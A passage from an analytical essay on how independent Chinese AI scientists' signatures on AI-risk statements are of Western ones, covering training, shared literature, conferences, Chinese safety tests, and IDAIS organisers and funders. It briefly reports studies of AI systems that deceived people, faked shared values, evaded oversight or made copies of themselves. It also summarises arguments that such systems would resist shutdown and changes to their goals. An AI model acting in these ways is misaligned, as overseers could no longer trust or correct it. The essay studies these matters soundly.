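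The usual measure is an odds ratio, which is the ratio of foreign-trained to home-trained signatories divided by the same ratio for the group they came from. By Bayes' theorem, it equals how many times as likely a foreign-trained member of that group was to sign as a home-trained one. A ratio of 1 means that training made no difference to who signed. A high ratio could mean that foreign training changes opinions, or only that organisers find people with foreign degrees easier to invite.

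There seems to be no published figure for the share of senior AI researchers in China who trained at Western universities, so the available evidence comes from groups that only partly resemble them. The newest data, from the Hoover Institution (2026), cover researchers credited on seven papers by DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. The other 126, or 46.5 per cent, had been affiliated with an institution abroad at some point.

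An affiliation is a much looser measure than a degree, and it can be brief. Johnston and Zegart's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, the 2025 edition of the same research, found that 63 per cent of the contributors with US ties had spent just one year in the United States. The Economist reports that none of R1's core contributors held a foreign degree. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* goes further and describes the whole team as educated in China, which is hard to reconcile with Hoover's finding that some of the authors trained in the United States.

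The Economist also studied the education of almost 4,000 authors from a random sample of 600 papers at NeurIPS 2025, the largest AI conference. Of the authors with a first degree from China, 68 per cent were still in the country. Among those who had gone abroad for a graduate degree, 28 per cent had returned. The article doesn't give the share of China-based authors with a foreign graduate degree, but these two figures set an upper limit on that share among authors who took their first degree in China.

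Let x be the share of Chinese first-degree holders who took a graduate degree abroad. If everyone else stayed in China, then

(1 − x) + 0.28x = 0.68

and x is 0.44. The returnees are 0.28 × 0.44, or about 12 per cent of the whole group, which makes them 18 per cent of those now in China. If some of the people who studied only in China later moved away, x must be smaller, and so must the returnees' share. The same calculation for 2019, when roughly a third were still in China and 12 per cent of the foreign-trained had returned, gives a ceiling of about 28 per cent.

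These authors are much younger than most of the signatories. The Economist cites figures from the data firm Digital Science showing that 47 per cent of China's active AI researchers are students. Tech Buzz China's *China AI Atlas*, an unreviewed database of nearly 11,000 researchers, lists 1,480 people in its 2025 doctoral cohort and 16 in its 2000 cohort. According to the atlas, people who study abroad tend to decide whether to return seven to ten years later. A conference sample therefore includes many people recently trained in China but few who may still return from abroad.

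Foreign training was also the usual way to become a leading researcher when the older signatories were starting out. MacroPolo (2020), a think-tank that tracked AI talent, found that most leading Chinese AI researchers of the time had left to study, work and live in the United States. In KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, the talent researcher Matt Sheehan says that five or ten years earlier, anyone who wanted to do the best AI research had to go there.

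Even at DeepSeek, the more eminent researchers are more likely to have foreign experience. The 80 authors with a US affiliation are the most accomplished group in Hoover's data, averaging 4,108 citations each. Only ten of the 31 people on the "Key Team", who appear on all seven papers, have worked solely at Chinese institutions, compared with just over half of all the authors.

Members of China's national academies are a more senior comparison group. Chinese officials have often cited figures from the 2000s according to which 81 per cent of Chinese Academy of Sciences members and 54 per cent of Chinese Academy of Engineering members had studied abroad. The figures are old, cover every science and probably count short visits, but they describe people roughly as senior as the Chinese signatories.

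| Comparison group | Share with foreign experience | What counts | Signatories on the same measure | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek authors, 2026 | 46.5% | Any affiliation abroad | 14 of 20 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek Key Team, 2026 | At most 68% | Any affiliation abroad | 14 of 20 | At least 1.1 |
| NeurIPS authors in China, 2025 | At most 18% | Graduate degree abroad | 13 of 20 | At least 8 |
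| Academy of Engineering, 2000s | 54% | Study or visit abroad | 15 of 20 | 2.6 |
| Academy of Sciences, 2000s | 81% | Study or visit abroad | 15 of 20 | 0.7 |

The count of signatories depends on the measure used, because Wang's job at Facebook is an affiliation but not a degree, and Tang's visits count only under the loosest measure. The Key Team's share is a maximum because some of the other 21 members may have no recorded affiliation.

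Age probably explains much of the ratio of 8. The other comparisons give ratios between about 0.7 and 2.7, and even those are imprecise because there are only 20 signatories. The first ratio in the table could be anywhere from 1 to 7 by chance alone. Foreign-trained scientists are probably somewhat over-represented among the signatories, perhaps by a factor of two, but the data are also consistent with no difference.

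Over-representation matters mainly for the opinion claim. If scientists with foreign degrees are twice as likely to sign, the lists are a poor guide to what the home-trained majority thinks, and the NeurIPS figures suggest that this majority is growing. For the risk claim, the raw share is still useful because it limits how many Chinese signatories could have learned an error abroad. A mistake that Western universities taught all their students could affect 11 of the 20, even if foreign-trained scientists were no more likely than others to sign.

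### What a degree could pass on

Most of these people are unlikely to have learnt to fear AI as students. AI safety became a recognisable research field only in the mid-2010s, and *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) dates the first Chinese concern to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. By then Yao had held his second doctorate for about four decades, and Xue and the two Zhangs had held theirs for more than 25 years.

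Chinese signatories who studied or worked at the same universities as prominent Western signatories were often there before those signatories began warning about AI risk. Xu Wei left Berkeley in 2010, several years before Russell began warning the public about uncontrolled AI. Fu Jie worked at Mila, but Bengio began to campaign on catastrophic risk only in 2023, the same year Hinton publicly raised the alarm. The most famous Western signatories did not learn their position at university, so a Chinese student of their generation could hardly have learnt it there with them.

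Yang, Lu and He are the exceptions among the 20. They finished their doctorates in Britain and the United States in the early 2020s, when both countries had active AI safety groups, so they could have learned the arguments about AI risk as students.

An older graduate might still have brought back habits of thought that make the risk claim look plausible, such as an engineer's attention to worst cases or the assumption that intelligence is a kind of computation with no natural limit. If such a habit were mistaken, the error would be hard to spot because nobody would remember being taught it. But computer science students in China learn much the same assumptions, often from the same textbooks. People with the same training can also disagree. LeCun spent a year as a researcher in Hinton's group in Toronto in the late 1980s and now rejects most of what Hinton says about the danger.

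Foreign study more plausibly gave the older signatories access to Western research and the people who do it. Yao can read a new American paper without waiting for a translation, and after three decades at American universities he knows many of the people who write them. Singer and colleagues credit an "internationally connected group of policy entrepreneurs" that includes Yao, Xue and Fu Ying with creating China's counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes. They also describe how Chinese academics carry international ideas to the country's leaders. On this account, a doctorate from the 1970s or 1990s mattered because it let its holder join a Western debate that began much later. Any error picked up in that debate should be attributed to shared literature and meetings.

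Scientists with degrees from Chinese universities may still be influenced by Western training through colleagues who have returned from abroad. *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, summarises a 2026 working paper by Ru and colleagues. One extra returnee at a typical institution was associated with a rise of about 17 per cent in the citation-based quality of work by local scientists who had never collaborated with a returnee. The study covered 1.2 million scholars, according to Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US*. It measured the quality of research, not opinions, and institutions that attract returnees may be improving anyway. Still, if methods and standards spread between colleagues, beliefs about AI could too. Tang, for example, has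 worked for years at a university where Yao, Xue and Ya-Qin Zhang are senior figures.

### Measured effects of training in other fields

The evidence is better for economists, who argue openly about which graduate schools produce which views. In *The Making of an Economist*, Colander and Klamer (1987) surveyed 212 doctoral students at six leading American universities. Students at Chicago and MIT differed widely on basic questions, such as whether inflation is mainly a monetary phenomenon. The survey couldn't show whether the schools had persuaded their students or attracted people who already agreed with them.

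The differences look smaller among established professors. *Views among Economists* (Gordon and Dahl, 2013) analysed the answers of about 40 prominent American economists to many policy questions. It found broad agreement, especially on questions with a large research literature, and no sign of opposing camps. *Consensus, Polarization, and Alignment in the Economics Profession* (Van Gunten, Martin and Teplitskiy, 2016) studied the same panel and did find a political dimension in the answers. It also found that economists closer in informal professional networks had more similar views.

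These studies suggest that a school's influence weakens where there is plenty of evidence to correct it. There is much less direct evidence about catastrophic AI risk than about inflation, so habits learned in training could matter more for views on AI risk. The network result also fits the idea that current contacts influence people's views more than their past education does, although people may choose contacts who already agree with them.

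In *Curriculum and Ideology*, Cantoni and colleagues (2017) surveyed about 2,000 Peking University students to test whether teaching can change political beliefs. Chinese provinces had introduced new school politics textbooks in different years, so the researchers could compare students who had used the old and new books. The new books shifted views in directions the government had intended, including more trust in officials and more doubt about free markets. Formal teaching can therefore change opinions when it addresses a subject directly, but the older signatories' degrees did not directly address AI risk.

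Han and Zweig (2010), in *Images of the World*, compared Chinese people who had returned from Canada and Japan with middle-class Chinese who had not studied abroad. The returnees were more favourable to international cooperation. They may have held this view before they left, since people who distrust foreigners are less likely to spend years among them. If studying abroad caused the difference, it would make returnees readier to sign a call for joint action by governments, but no more convinced that AI is dangerous.

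Teaching can also change the judgements of experienced professionals. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2022) studied an intensive economics course, lasting a couple of weeks, that about 40 per cent of US federal judges had attended by 1990. Afterwards the judges used more economic language in their opinions and ruled more often against regulators. Such effects are another reason to look beyond the doctorate when comparing the signatories' training.

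### How much shared error comes from training

None of these studies measures error about AI, so any estimate must rely on judgement. In the earlier worked example, training accounted for 0.10 of the total variance in signatories' errors, but that number was invented. The biographies suggest that this figure is too high.

Three of the 20 signatories with known backgrounds (15 per cent) took Western doctorates recently enough to have learnt about AI safety as students. Suppose that between 5 and 20 per cent of the variance in their errors comes from training they share with Western signatories. Another eight (40 per cent) took Western degrees earlier and could have acquired only general habits of thought, so a range of 0.5 to 5 per cent seems reasonable for them. The seven trained in China and the two trained elsewhere in Asia count as zero. The average contribution to the correlation between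 countries is then

- at the low end, 0.15 × 0.05 + 0.40 × 0.005 = 0.01
- at the high end, 0.15 × 0.20 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.05

The high end is generous, because older Western signatories such as Hinton and Russell never had the training that the three younger Chinese signatories received. But scientists trained in China may have picked up some of the same habits from returnees. Giving the other nine people the same 5 per cent as the older returnees would raise the high end to about 0.07.

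If the other cross-border sources of error still total 0.15, an invented figure, and training adds 0.01 to 0.05, then training accounts for between 6 and 25 per cent of the error shared across the two countries. A middle value of 0.03 makes it about a sixth. With ten signatories on each side and a correlation of 0.5 within each country, the effective number of independent signatories would be 2.86 if training added nothing, 2.82 if it added 0.01 and 2.67 if it added 0.05. Shared training therefore reduces the effective number by at most about a fifth of one signatory.

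A survey could improve on this estimate by comparing foreign-trained and home-trained researchers of the same age at the same Chinese institutions. If the two groups gave similar probabilities of catastrophe, the estimate for training should be near the bottom of the range. A large gap would support a higher estimate, provided the foreign-trained researchers also reported what they had believed before going abroad.

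## Shared literature, conferences and evidence

The older signatories joined the debate about AI risk as mature scientists, so what they have read and heard since about 2015 probably matters more than what they learnt as students. Western authors wrote most of the early literature on catastrophic AI risk. If one of its central arguments is wrong, Chinese and Western readers could both have accepted the same mistake.

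### How the arguments reached China

Three popular books set out the main arguments, and each appeared in Chinese about a year after the original. *Superintelligence*, by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, came out in 2014 and in Chinese in 2015. Tegmark's *Life 3.0* came out in 2017 and in Chinese in 2018, and Russell's *Human Compatible* came out in 2019 and in Chinese in 2020. The Chinese dates are for the mainland editions; they come from general knowledge and could be off by some months.

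Bostrom argues that a machine can be highly intelligent and have almost any goal, so a very capable one need not care about people. He also argues that almost any goal gives the machine a reason to stay switched on, gather resources and stop anyone from changing the goal. Russell argues that because engineers give AI systems a fixed objective, a capable system will sacrifice whatever the objective leaves out. He concludes that machines should stay uncertain about what people want and defer to them.

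Most of the Chinese signatories publish in English and did not need a translation. The Chinese editions matter more for students and officials, and therefore for the opinion claim. Some students met the idea earlier, in the standard AI textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig, which included the end of the human race among the possible results of success in AI. Its second edition appeared in Chinese in 2004. The discussion probably changed few minds, because it took up only a few of the book's roughly one thousand pages.

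Since 2020 the arguments have also reached China through Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that advises on AI safety and holds meetings about it. Its founder, Brian Tse, has signed two of the statements. He had earlier been an affiliate of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, which was then part of Bostrom's institute. In June 2023 Concordia AI helped to run a forum on safety and alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) at the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Hinton and Russell spoke at the conference, and Russell held a public conversation with Yao. The signatories Zhang HongJiang, Huang Tiejun and Wang Zhongyuan have all led the academy.

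Yao signed his first statement four months after that conversation, so Russell may have influenced him. Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng Yi and Xianyuan Zhan had signed the extinction statement in May, before the conference, so it cannot explain their first signatures.

At the academy's next conference, in June 2024, Chinese and Western speakers discussed AI safety on a panel. According to Singer and colleagues, Tegmark's remarks prompted several of the Chinese panellists to express enthusiasm for a Chinese AI safety institute. China's counterpart to the Western institutes debuted in Paris eight months later. The panellists were taking up a foreign idea, since Britain and the United States had announced the first two institutes in November 2023. But their belief in the danger need not have come from Tegmark, since people without that belief would have had less reason to want an institute.

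Singer and colleagues describe two processes. In one, ideas from abroad spread into China and took a local form. For example, AI companies at the Seoul summit of May 2024 promised to set risk thresholds that would trigger safety measures. Only one Chinese company, Zhipu AI, signed at the time, but a Chinese industry alliance later drew up its own version, which 17 companies signed. In the other, concern had been developing among Chinese technical experts since at least the late 2010s, before the summits and joint statements began.

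The second process reduces the discount only if those early worries arose independently. The dates don't settle whether they did, because Bostrom's book had been on sale in Chinese since 2015 and could have prompted them.

Ideas have also travelled from China to the West. Xue Lan led the drafting of a report, published by several Chinese institutions in July 2024, that described AI safety as a global public good. Two months later the participants in the Venice meeting used the same description. Since January 2025 both sides have also had a common summary of the evidence, the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio led the work, Zeng Yi sat on its expert panel, Ya-Qin Zhang was a senior adviser and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was one of the writers. Chinese and Western readers who rely on the report will share any mistakes in it. But its Chinese contributors had a chance to correct mistakes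 before it was published, which Chinese readers of Bostrom's book did not.

### The research conferences

Chinese and Western AI researchers publish at the same few conferences. The largest is NeurIPS, which received 21,575 papers in 2025 and accepted 5,290, according to KrASIA. Tsinghua was the most common author affiliation on accepted papers, ahead of Google, Peking University and the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. China overtook the United States that year in the number of papers presented, according to The Wire China. Both outlets relied on an analysis by AI World, a project that maps the AI industry.

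Some of that overtaking may come from a change in counting. In *From Beijing to San Francisco*, Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) counted every paper accepted in 2025, while the previous year's analysis had covered mainly papers that reviewers singled out. American institutions do better among the selected papers. At ICLR, another leading conference, Chinese institutions had about 40 per cent of the author affiliations on ordinary papers in April 2026 and 30 per cent on the few chosen for talks, while the American shares were the reverse (AI World, *Most ICLR papers written in China*, 2026). Switching from selected papers to all papers would therefore have moved China up even if nothing else had changed.

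Researchers in the two countries now belong to one technical community, but they don't necessarily exchange views about catastrophe. The great majority of conference papers are about making systems faster or more accurate, and a researcher can read hundreds of them without encountering an argument about extinction. The papers are more likely to spread shared ways of measuring AI progress. If the standard tests exaggerate how quickly AI is improving, for instance, scientists in both countries will tend to expect dangerous systems too soon.

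Chinese researchers have had less influence over which large questions the conferences discuss. NeurIPS invited 13 people to give the main talks at its December 2026 conference. One of them is Liu Tieyan of Beijing's Zhongguancun Academy, who previously spent more than 20 years at Microsoft's research laboratories. According to 网易's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026), he is the first person from a mainland Chinese university or research institute to give such a talk at the main venue. Tang Jie, one of the signatories, took part in an invited panel on large models in 2023. Because so few Chinese speakers have set the agenda, any mistaken assumption about where AI is heading is more likely to have spread from West to East than the reverse.

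### The NeurIPS dispute of March 2026

In March 2026 a dispute over US sanctions threatened to split this community. On 23 March the California-based foundation that runs NeurIPS announced in its 2026 author handbook that it could not accept submissions from anyone on the US list of "Specially Designated Nationals", or from anyone affiliated with them. The handbook linked to a government search tool that also covers many other restrictions. Chinese readers took the rule to exclude companies such as Huawei, SenseTime and Megvii.

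The China Computer Federation, the main professional body for the field, responded on 25 March by asking Chinese researchers to stop submitting papers to NeurIPS and to refuse to review for it. It also threatened to remove the conference from its list of recommended venues if the organisers did not correct the rule. 环球网's *中国科协、中国计算机学会发布声明!* (2026) quotes this condition in Chinese. The Chinese Association of Automation called for a boycott the next day, Global Times reported. Some senior researchers resigned from their roles at the conference, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026).

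Some of the objections came from outside China. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, announced on 26 March that she would not review for NeurIPS that year, as The Transmitter reported in *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026).

On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of scientific societies, stopped accepting applications for funding to attend NeurIPS 2026. Its *Statement* (2026) also barred applicants for CAST projects from listing papers from the conference as their representative work, but CAST agreed to recognise the influence of such papers if a Chinese scientific society had assessed them.

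NeurIPS reversed course the same day. In an apology still on its website, NeurIPS (2026) blames a miscommunication with its lawyers and says it never meant to exclude anyone beyond what the law requires. The organisers replaced the link and rewrote the policy, but they still apply US sanctions law, as they are required to.

The Wire China reported that CAST kept its policy after the apology. A Chinese scientist who had helped oversee reviewing in earlier years told the publication that many of his peers would not submit because they feared harming their careers. National bodies also asked the organisers of Chinese conferences how to make their events more competitive. Lijun Wu, a Chinese member of the NeurIPS organising committee, wrote, "We cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others."

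Other signs suggest the channel survived. The organising committee still includes people from Peking University and the Chinese company Ant Group, and Liu accepted his invitation. Official disapproval may also have less effect on submissions than on public statements. The China Computer Federation had downgraded another conference, IJCAI, but Chinese authors still sent it more papers than anyone else in 2026, according to 雷峰网's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*. Visa problems did more than the downgrade to keep them from attending.

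### Whether a weaker channel makes agreement more independent

Scientific contact between China and the United States was already declining. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications and found that joint AI work by Chinese and American researchers peaked in 2019, The Wire China reported. *Science in the crosshairs* (Peng, 2026) reports that by mid-2026 the US Congress was discussing a ban on using federal research money for work with certain Chinese institutions.

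All ten joint statements therefore appeared after joint research had begun to decline. Co-authorship is unlikely to have produced the agreement, but this doesn't make the agreement independent, because a scientist in Beijing can download an American paper on the day it appears without having met its authors.

Future signatures would be more independent only if the signatories formed their views after the separation and from different material. Ya-Qin Zhang would still know the arguments he knew in 2023 even if he stopped attending a conference. A student who starts in 2027, reads mostly Chinese research and works on Chinese models might make mistakes for different reasons than earlier signatories.

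Even then the gain would be modest. In the earlier worked example with ten signatories on each side, literature contributed an invented 0.10 to the correlation of 0.25 between countries. Halving that contribution lowers the correlation to 0.20 and raises the effective number from 2.50 to 2.67, if the correlation within each country stays at 0.5. That correlation may rise, however, because researchers who read mainly work from their own country could come to share more errors with one another.

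A complete break between the two groups would make them more independent but could also make each less reliable. Scientists who attend the same conferences can criticise one another's work, and a conclusion that has survived foreign criticism deserves more trust than one that was never exposed to it.

### Borrowed arguments and checkable observations

Bostrom could have made the same argument whether or not advanced AI will turn out to be dangerous, and the same is true of some of the signatories' own arguments. Singer and colleagues quote a speech at a 2024 Shanghai conference in which Yao said that humans had learnt how to make "a new species" far more powerful than themselves. Hinton and Russell have often drawn similar comparisons. The comparison may be apt, but eminent people can agree on it without having tested whether AI systems will compete with humans as a species would.

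Someone who learned an argument from others can still add support for it by checking it carefully. Yao is known for his work in the theory of computation, where much of the work is finding gaps in proofs. If he checked each step of the argument and would have rejected it over a faulty one, his agreement is the kind of check that Goldman and Barnett credit. His public remarks don't show how closely he examined it.

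Experimental results are different because they depend partly on how AI systems actually behave. Singer and colleagues cite Anthropic and OpenAI for reports of systems that deceived people to reach an objective, pretended to share human values or evaded oversight. A scientist who has read those reports has better grounds for concern than one who has read only Bostrom.

But most Chinese scientists could not repeat the experiments. Neither company offers its models in mainland China, and outsiders in any country lack access to the training process. If the researchers designed a scenario so contrived that the behaviour means little, Western and Chinese readers could share the error of overestimating the danger.

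### Safety tests by Chinese laboratories

Chinese laboratories can avoid this dependence by running their own tests. Several already assess models for catastrophic risks, including whether they could help someone make dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues describe these assessments as similar to international ones and add that their quality is sometimes unclear. Using similar tests makes results comparable, but any flaws in a borrowed test will also affect the laboratory's results.

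Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American laboratory tests for a dangerous ability. The test always detects the ability when it is present, but also gives a positive result 20 per cent of the time when it is absent. A design flaw accounts for 15 of those 20 percentage points, and a mistake in carrying out the test accounts for the other 5. A positive result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 5. A Chinese laboratory that repeats the design on the same kind of system will repeat the flaw but not the mistake. If the ability is absent and the first result was positive, the repeat will also be positive three times in four. A second positive result therefore multiplies the ratio by 4/3, to about 6.7. A positive result from a Chinese test with an unrelated design and the same reliability would raise it to 25. On a logarithmic scale, the repeat provides about 18 per cent as much evidence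 as the unrelated test.

Four Chinese projects fall at different points between these cases. The table is based on general knowledge of the projects, not a new check of their papers.

| Project | Origin of the test | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| SALAD-Bench, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2024 | Chinese classification of harms; questions largely from Western public datasets and an OpenAI model | Chinese and Western |
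| Self-replication study, Fudan University, 2024 | Method based on OpenAI's and Google's, with Fudan's own software | One American, one Chinese |
| Frontier risk report, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2025 | Mixture of Western and Chinese tests | Chinese and Western |
| Risk monitoring platform, Concordia AI, 2025 | Mostly public Western tests | Chinese and Western |

Concordia AI's platform adds the least independence. One of its tests is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge useful for building weapons. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement, helped to create it. If a high score on WMDP is a poor guide to whether a model could help a terrorist in practice, Concordia AI's results will mislead in the same way as American ones. The platform can show that high scores are not limited to American models.

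SALAD-Bench is partly independent of Western work. The Shanghai laboratory decided how to classify the harms, including biological and nuclear threats, but many of the questions came from earlier Western collections. If those collections were wrong about which questions a dangerous model would answer, SALAD-Bench could contain the same error.

The Fudan study is the most interesting case because its team borrowed a method and got a different answer. Xudong Pan, who later signed the Shanghai statement, and his colleagues gave two models software for running commands on the computer that stored them, and told them to make working copies of themselves. Meta's Llama model succeeded in 50 per cent of trials and Alibaba's Qwen model in 90 per cent. OpenAI and Google had reported a very low risk of self-replication for their own, more capable models. The team evidently did not copy the companies'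 conclusion, so its result deserves more weight than a routine replication.

Its bearing on the risk claim is less clear. The team concluded that the models had crossed a red line, but the Beijing participants had named self-replication as a red line nine months earlier, so the choice of what to test may have come from the joint discussions. Copying files and starting a program are also ordinary tasks for a computer administrator. Doing them on request, on a machine where the model can reach its own files, does not show that the model could break out of a guarded system or would try to.

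The Shanghai AI Laboratory reached a calmer conclusion in July 2025. Using a framework it had written with Concordia AI, it sorted models into green, yellow and red zones for seven kinds of risk, and no model reached a red zone. On self-replication, most models were in the green zone and some reasoning models were in the yellow. Two leading Chinese laboratories thus gave different answers about the same ability within eight months, largely because they set different thresholds. This disagreement is mild evidence of independent judgement, since neither laboratory simply adopted the most alarming result available. It also means that Fudan's finding is not a settled Chinese confirmation of the danger.

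### Nuclear winter as a precedent

Research on nuclear winter in the 1980s shows how much a borrowed method can add. In a December 1983 paper in *Science*, Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues calculated that smoke from burning cities after a nuclear war would block sunlight and freeze much of the land. Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov, at the Soviet Academy of Sciences in Moscow, also found severe cooling. Sagan and others cited the Soviet work as support from the opposing side of the Cold War.

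Aleksandrov had worked with American climate modellers during visits to the United States, and the Moscow group's model descended from one developed at the University of California, Los Angeles. The group also used smoke scenarios much like the American ones, so its calculation could not show whether the Americans had overestimated the smoke. But because the Soviet model included winds and geography, it could test whether the cooling was a by-product of the simpler model used by Turco's team, which treated the atmosphere as a single vertical column.

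In 1986 two American climate scientists, Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, used a more detailed model to argue that the cooling would be much milder, though still dangerous. The Soviet result had made it less likely that the finding came from a single simplification, but it did not resolve the most doubtful assumption, the amount of smoke, which scientists still dispute. A Chinese laboratory that runs an American test on a Chinese model provides much the same kind of evidence.

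### How much shared error comes from the literature

Shared literature probably causes more shared errors than shared training does. Only three of the 20 signatories with known backgrounds are likely to have encountered the arguments about AI risk as students at Western universities, but nearly all 28 Chinese signatories could have read them since. Broomell and Budescu's finding that common information matters most in making experts agree also supports this.

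Hinton, Bengio and LeCun know the literature equally well and still disagree, which shows that a large part of their error is individual. Their disagreement doesn't rule out a large shared error from the literature as well, because a shared error would push all their views in the same direction and leave the distances between them unchanged.

About a quarter of the 28 work on testing AI systems or making them safe: Xudong Pan, Yang Yaodong, Lu Chaochao, Tian Tian, Zeng Yi, Wei Kai and Hu Naying. They have seen some of the evidence at first hand. Suppose that common literature adds between 0.10 and 0.30 to the error correlation between a Western signatory and one of the other 21, and half as much for these seven. The low figure fits a reader who treats most of what he shares with the West as real evidence and weighs it for himself. The high figure fits one who relies mainly on a few famous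 arguments and on Western reports that he cannot check. The average contribution is then

- at the low end, 0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.09
- at the high end, 0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.26

The middle of the range is about 0.17, well above the 0.10 in the worked example. If training adds 0.03, and organisers and joint drafting add the invented 0.05, literature and common evidence account for roughly half to three quarters of the error the two countries share.

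With ten signatories on each side and a correlation of 0.5 within each country, the effective number of independent signatories would be 3.17 if shared literature added no correlation between the two sides. It falls to 2.78 at the low end of the range for the literature's effect and 2.25 at the high end, a loss of about 0.4 to 0.9. Tests that Chinese laboratories designed themselves and ran on models trained in China would justify an estimate near 2.78, but few exist so far.

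## Organisers, funders and the joint drafting of the text

Of the 28 known Chinese signatories, 25 signed a text from an IDAIS meeting, where a few dozen people talked for two to four days and then endorsed a single statement. That is closer contact with Western colleagues than reading the same papers, which scientists can still judge separately. A US non-profit ran the meetings, and Western philanthropists gave or pledged it at least $2.7 million. If the organisers framed the problem badly, both sides could have picked up the same mistake at the meetings.

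### Who convened and hosted the meetings

Two of the four scientists who convened the first meeting, Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, worked in Beijing. A Western group, FAR.AI, did the practical work. According to its page *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, FAR.AI developed the Oxford meeting with Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who went on to found the Safe AI Forum. FAR.AI then acted as the Forum's fiscal sponsor, meaning it took in donations for the new group and gave it a legal home.

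The announcement *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) says the separation was complete by May 2025. At the time, Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, sat on the Forum's board in a personal capacity, and the two teams planned to stay in close contact because their missions overlap.

Each meeting also had partners, and several of the people who ran those partners signed the resulting statement.

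| Meeting | Hosts and partners | Their people among the signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 2023 | CHAI, FAR.AI, Ditchley Foundation | Russell; Gleave, Heide, McGurk |
| Beijing, 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Gleave, Heide, McGurk; Huang Tiejun, Wang Zhongyuan, Zhang HongJiang |
| Venice, 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | Gleave, Heide, McGurk, Isabella Duan, Saad Siddiqui; Dawn Nakagawa |
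| Shanghai, 2025 | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | At least Yao, He Tianxing and Lu Chaochao |
| London, 2026 | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Full list not public |

Chinese institutions co-hosted two of the five meetings, so the framing was probably not entirely Western. Yao heads the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. The Beijing academy and the Shanghai laboratory are government-backed research institutes that had their own reasons to want a say in the programme.

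Local hosting can also put pressure on signatories. He Tianxing works at the Qi Zhi Institute and teaches in the Tsinghua institute where Yao is dean. A junior researcher might find it awkward to refuse to sign a statement that his dean had helped to launch. But this pressure is between Chinese researchers, so it makes their signatures less independent of one another without making them less independent of the Western ones.

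Hosts did not always sign. IDAIS names Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, among the prominent people at the Shanghai meeting, but he is not among the 15 Chinese names on the available list of signatories. There is no public explanation for his absence from the list.

### Who paid

All known grants to the Safe AI Forum come from three funders. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended two grants totalling $1,167,513 for the Forum's work on AI policy. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, lists the same sum. This is the same money, because Good Ventures pays for most of what Open Philanthropy recommends.

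The second funder is Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to build Skype and has supported work on AI risk for many years. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee* page, which covers one of the ways he gives, confirms a gift of $500,000 to IDAIS in 2024. The fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists a further $580,000 for the Forum, payable through FAR.AI, though the fund warns that some recommended grants might not go through.

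The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* page records $300,000 for IDAIS in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. Packard is a general American foundation, better known for supporting conservation and reproductive health than AI. The known total is $2,697,513, of which Open Philanthropy and Tallinn provided 83 per cent. The co-hosts' contributions are not public.

The two largest funders also fund the organisers of other statements. The Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) names the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and CHAI as organisers. The next table totals the two funders' grants to these three, the Safe AI Forum and the Center for AI Safety, including its Action Fund. Tallinn's figures come from the two lists above and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025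 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Open Philanthropy's figures outside the first column come from general knowledge and are approximate.

| Funder | Safe AI Forum | Center for AI Safety | Red Lines organisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $1.08 million (2024) | $6.13 million (2024–25) | $0.48 million (2024–25), none of it to CHAI |
| Open Philanthropy | $1.17 million | About $9 million (2022–23) | About $17 million to CHAI (2016–21) |
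| Packard Foundation | $0.45 million (2025–26) | None found | None found |

Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised the superintelligence statement. He has therefore funded or co-founded an organiser of eight of the ten statements, all except the *Science* article and the containment letter. His grants have also gone to some of the scientists' own institutions. In 2024 he gave $4 million to a safety programme at Mila, and in 2025 the fund recommended $311,000 for the Oxford initiative that later co-hosted the London meeting.

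The Safe AI Forum states that it takes no money from corporate AI laboratories. That rules out the simplest suspicion, that companies pay for warnings to get rules that would burden their smaller rivals. There are still other connections to companies, because Tallinn led the first large investment round in Anthropic in 2021 and Moskovitz also invested. Company employees have also signed the statements, including Sam Bowman of Anthropic at Venice and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, at Beijing.

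### Organisers and funders who signed

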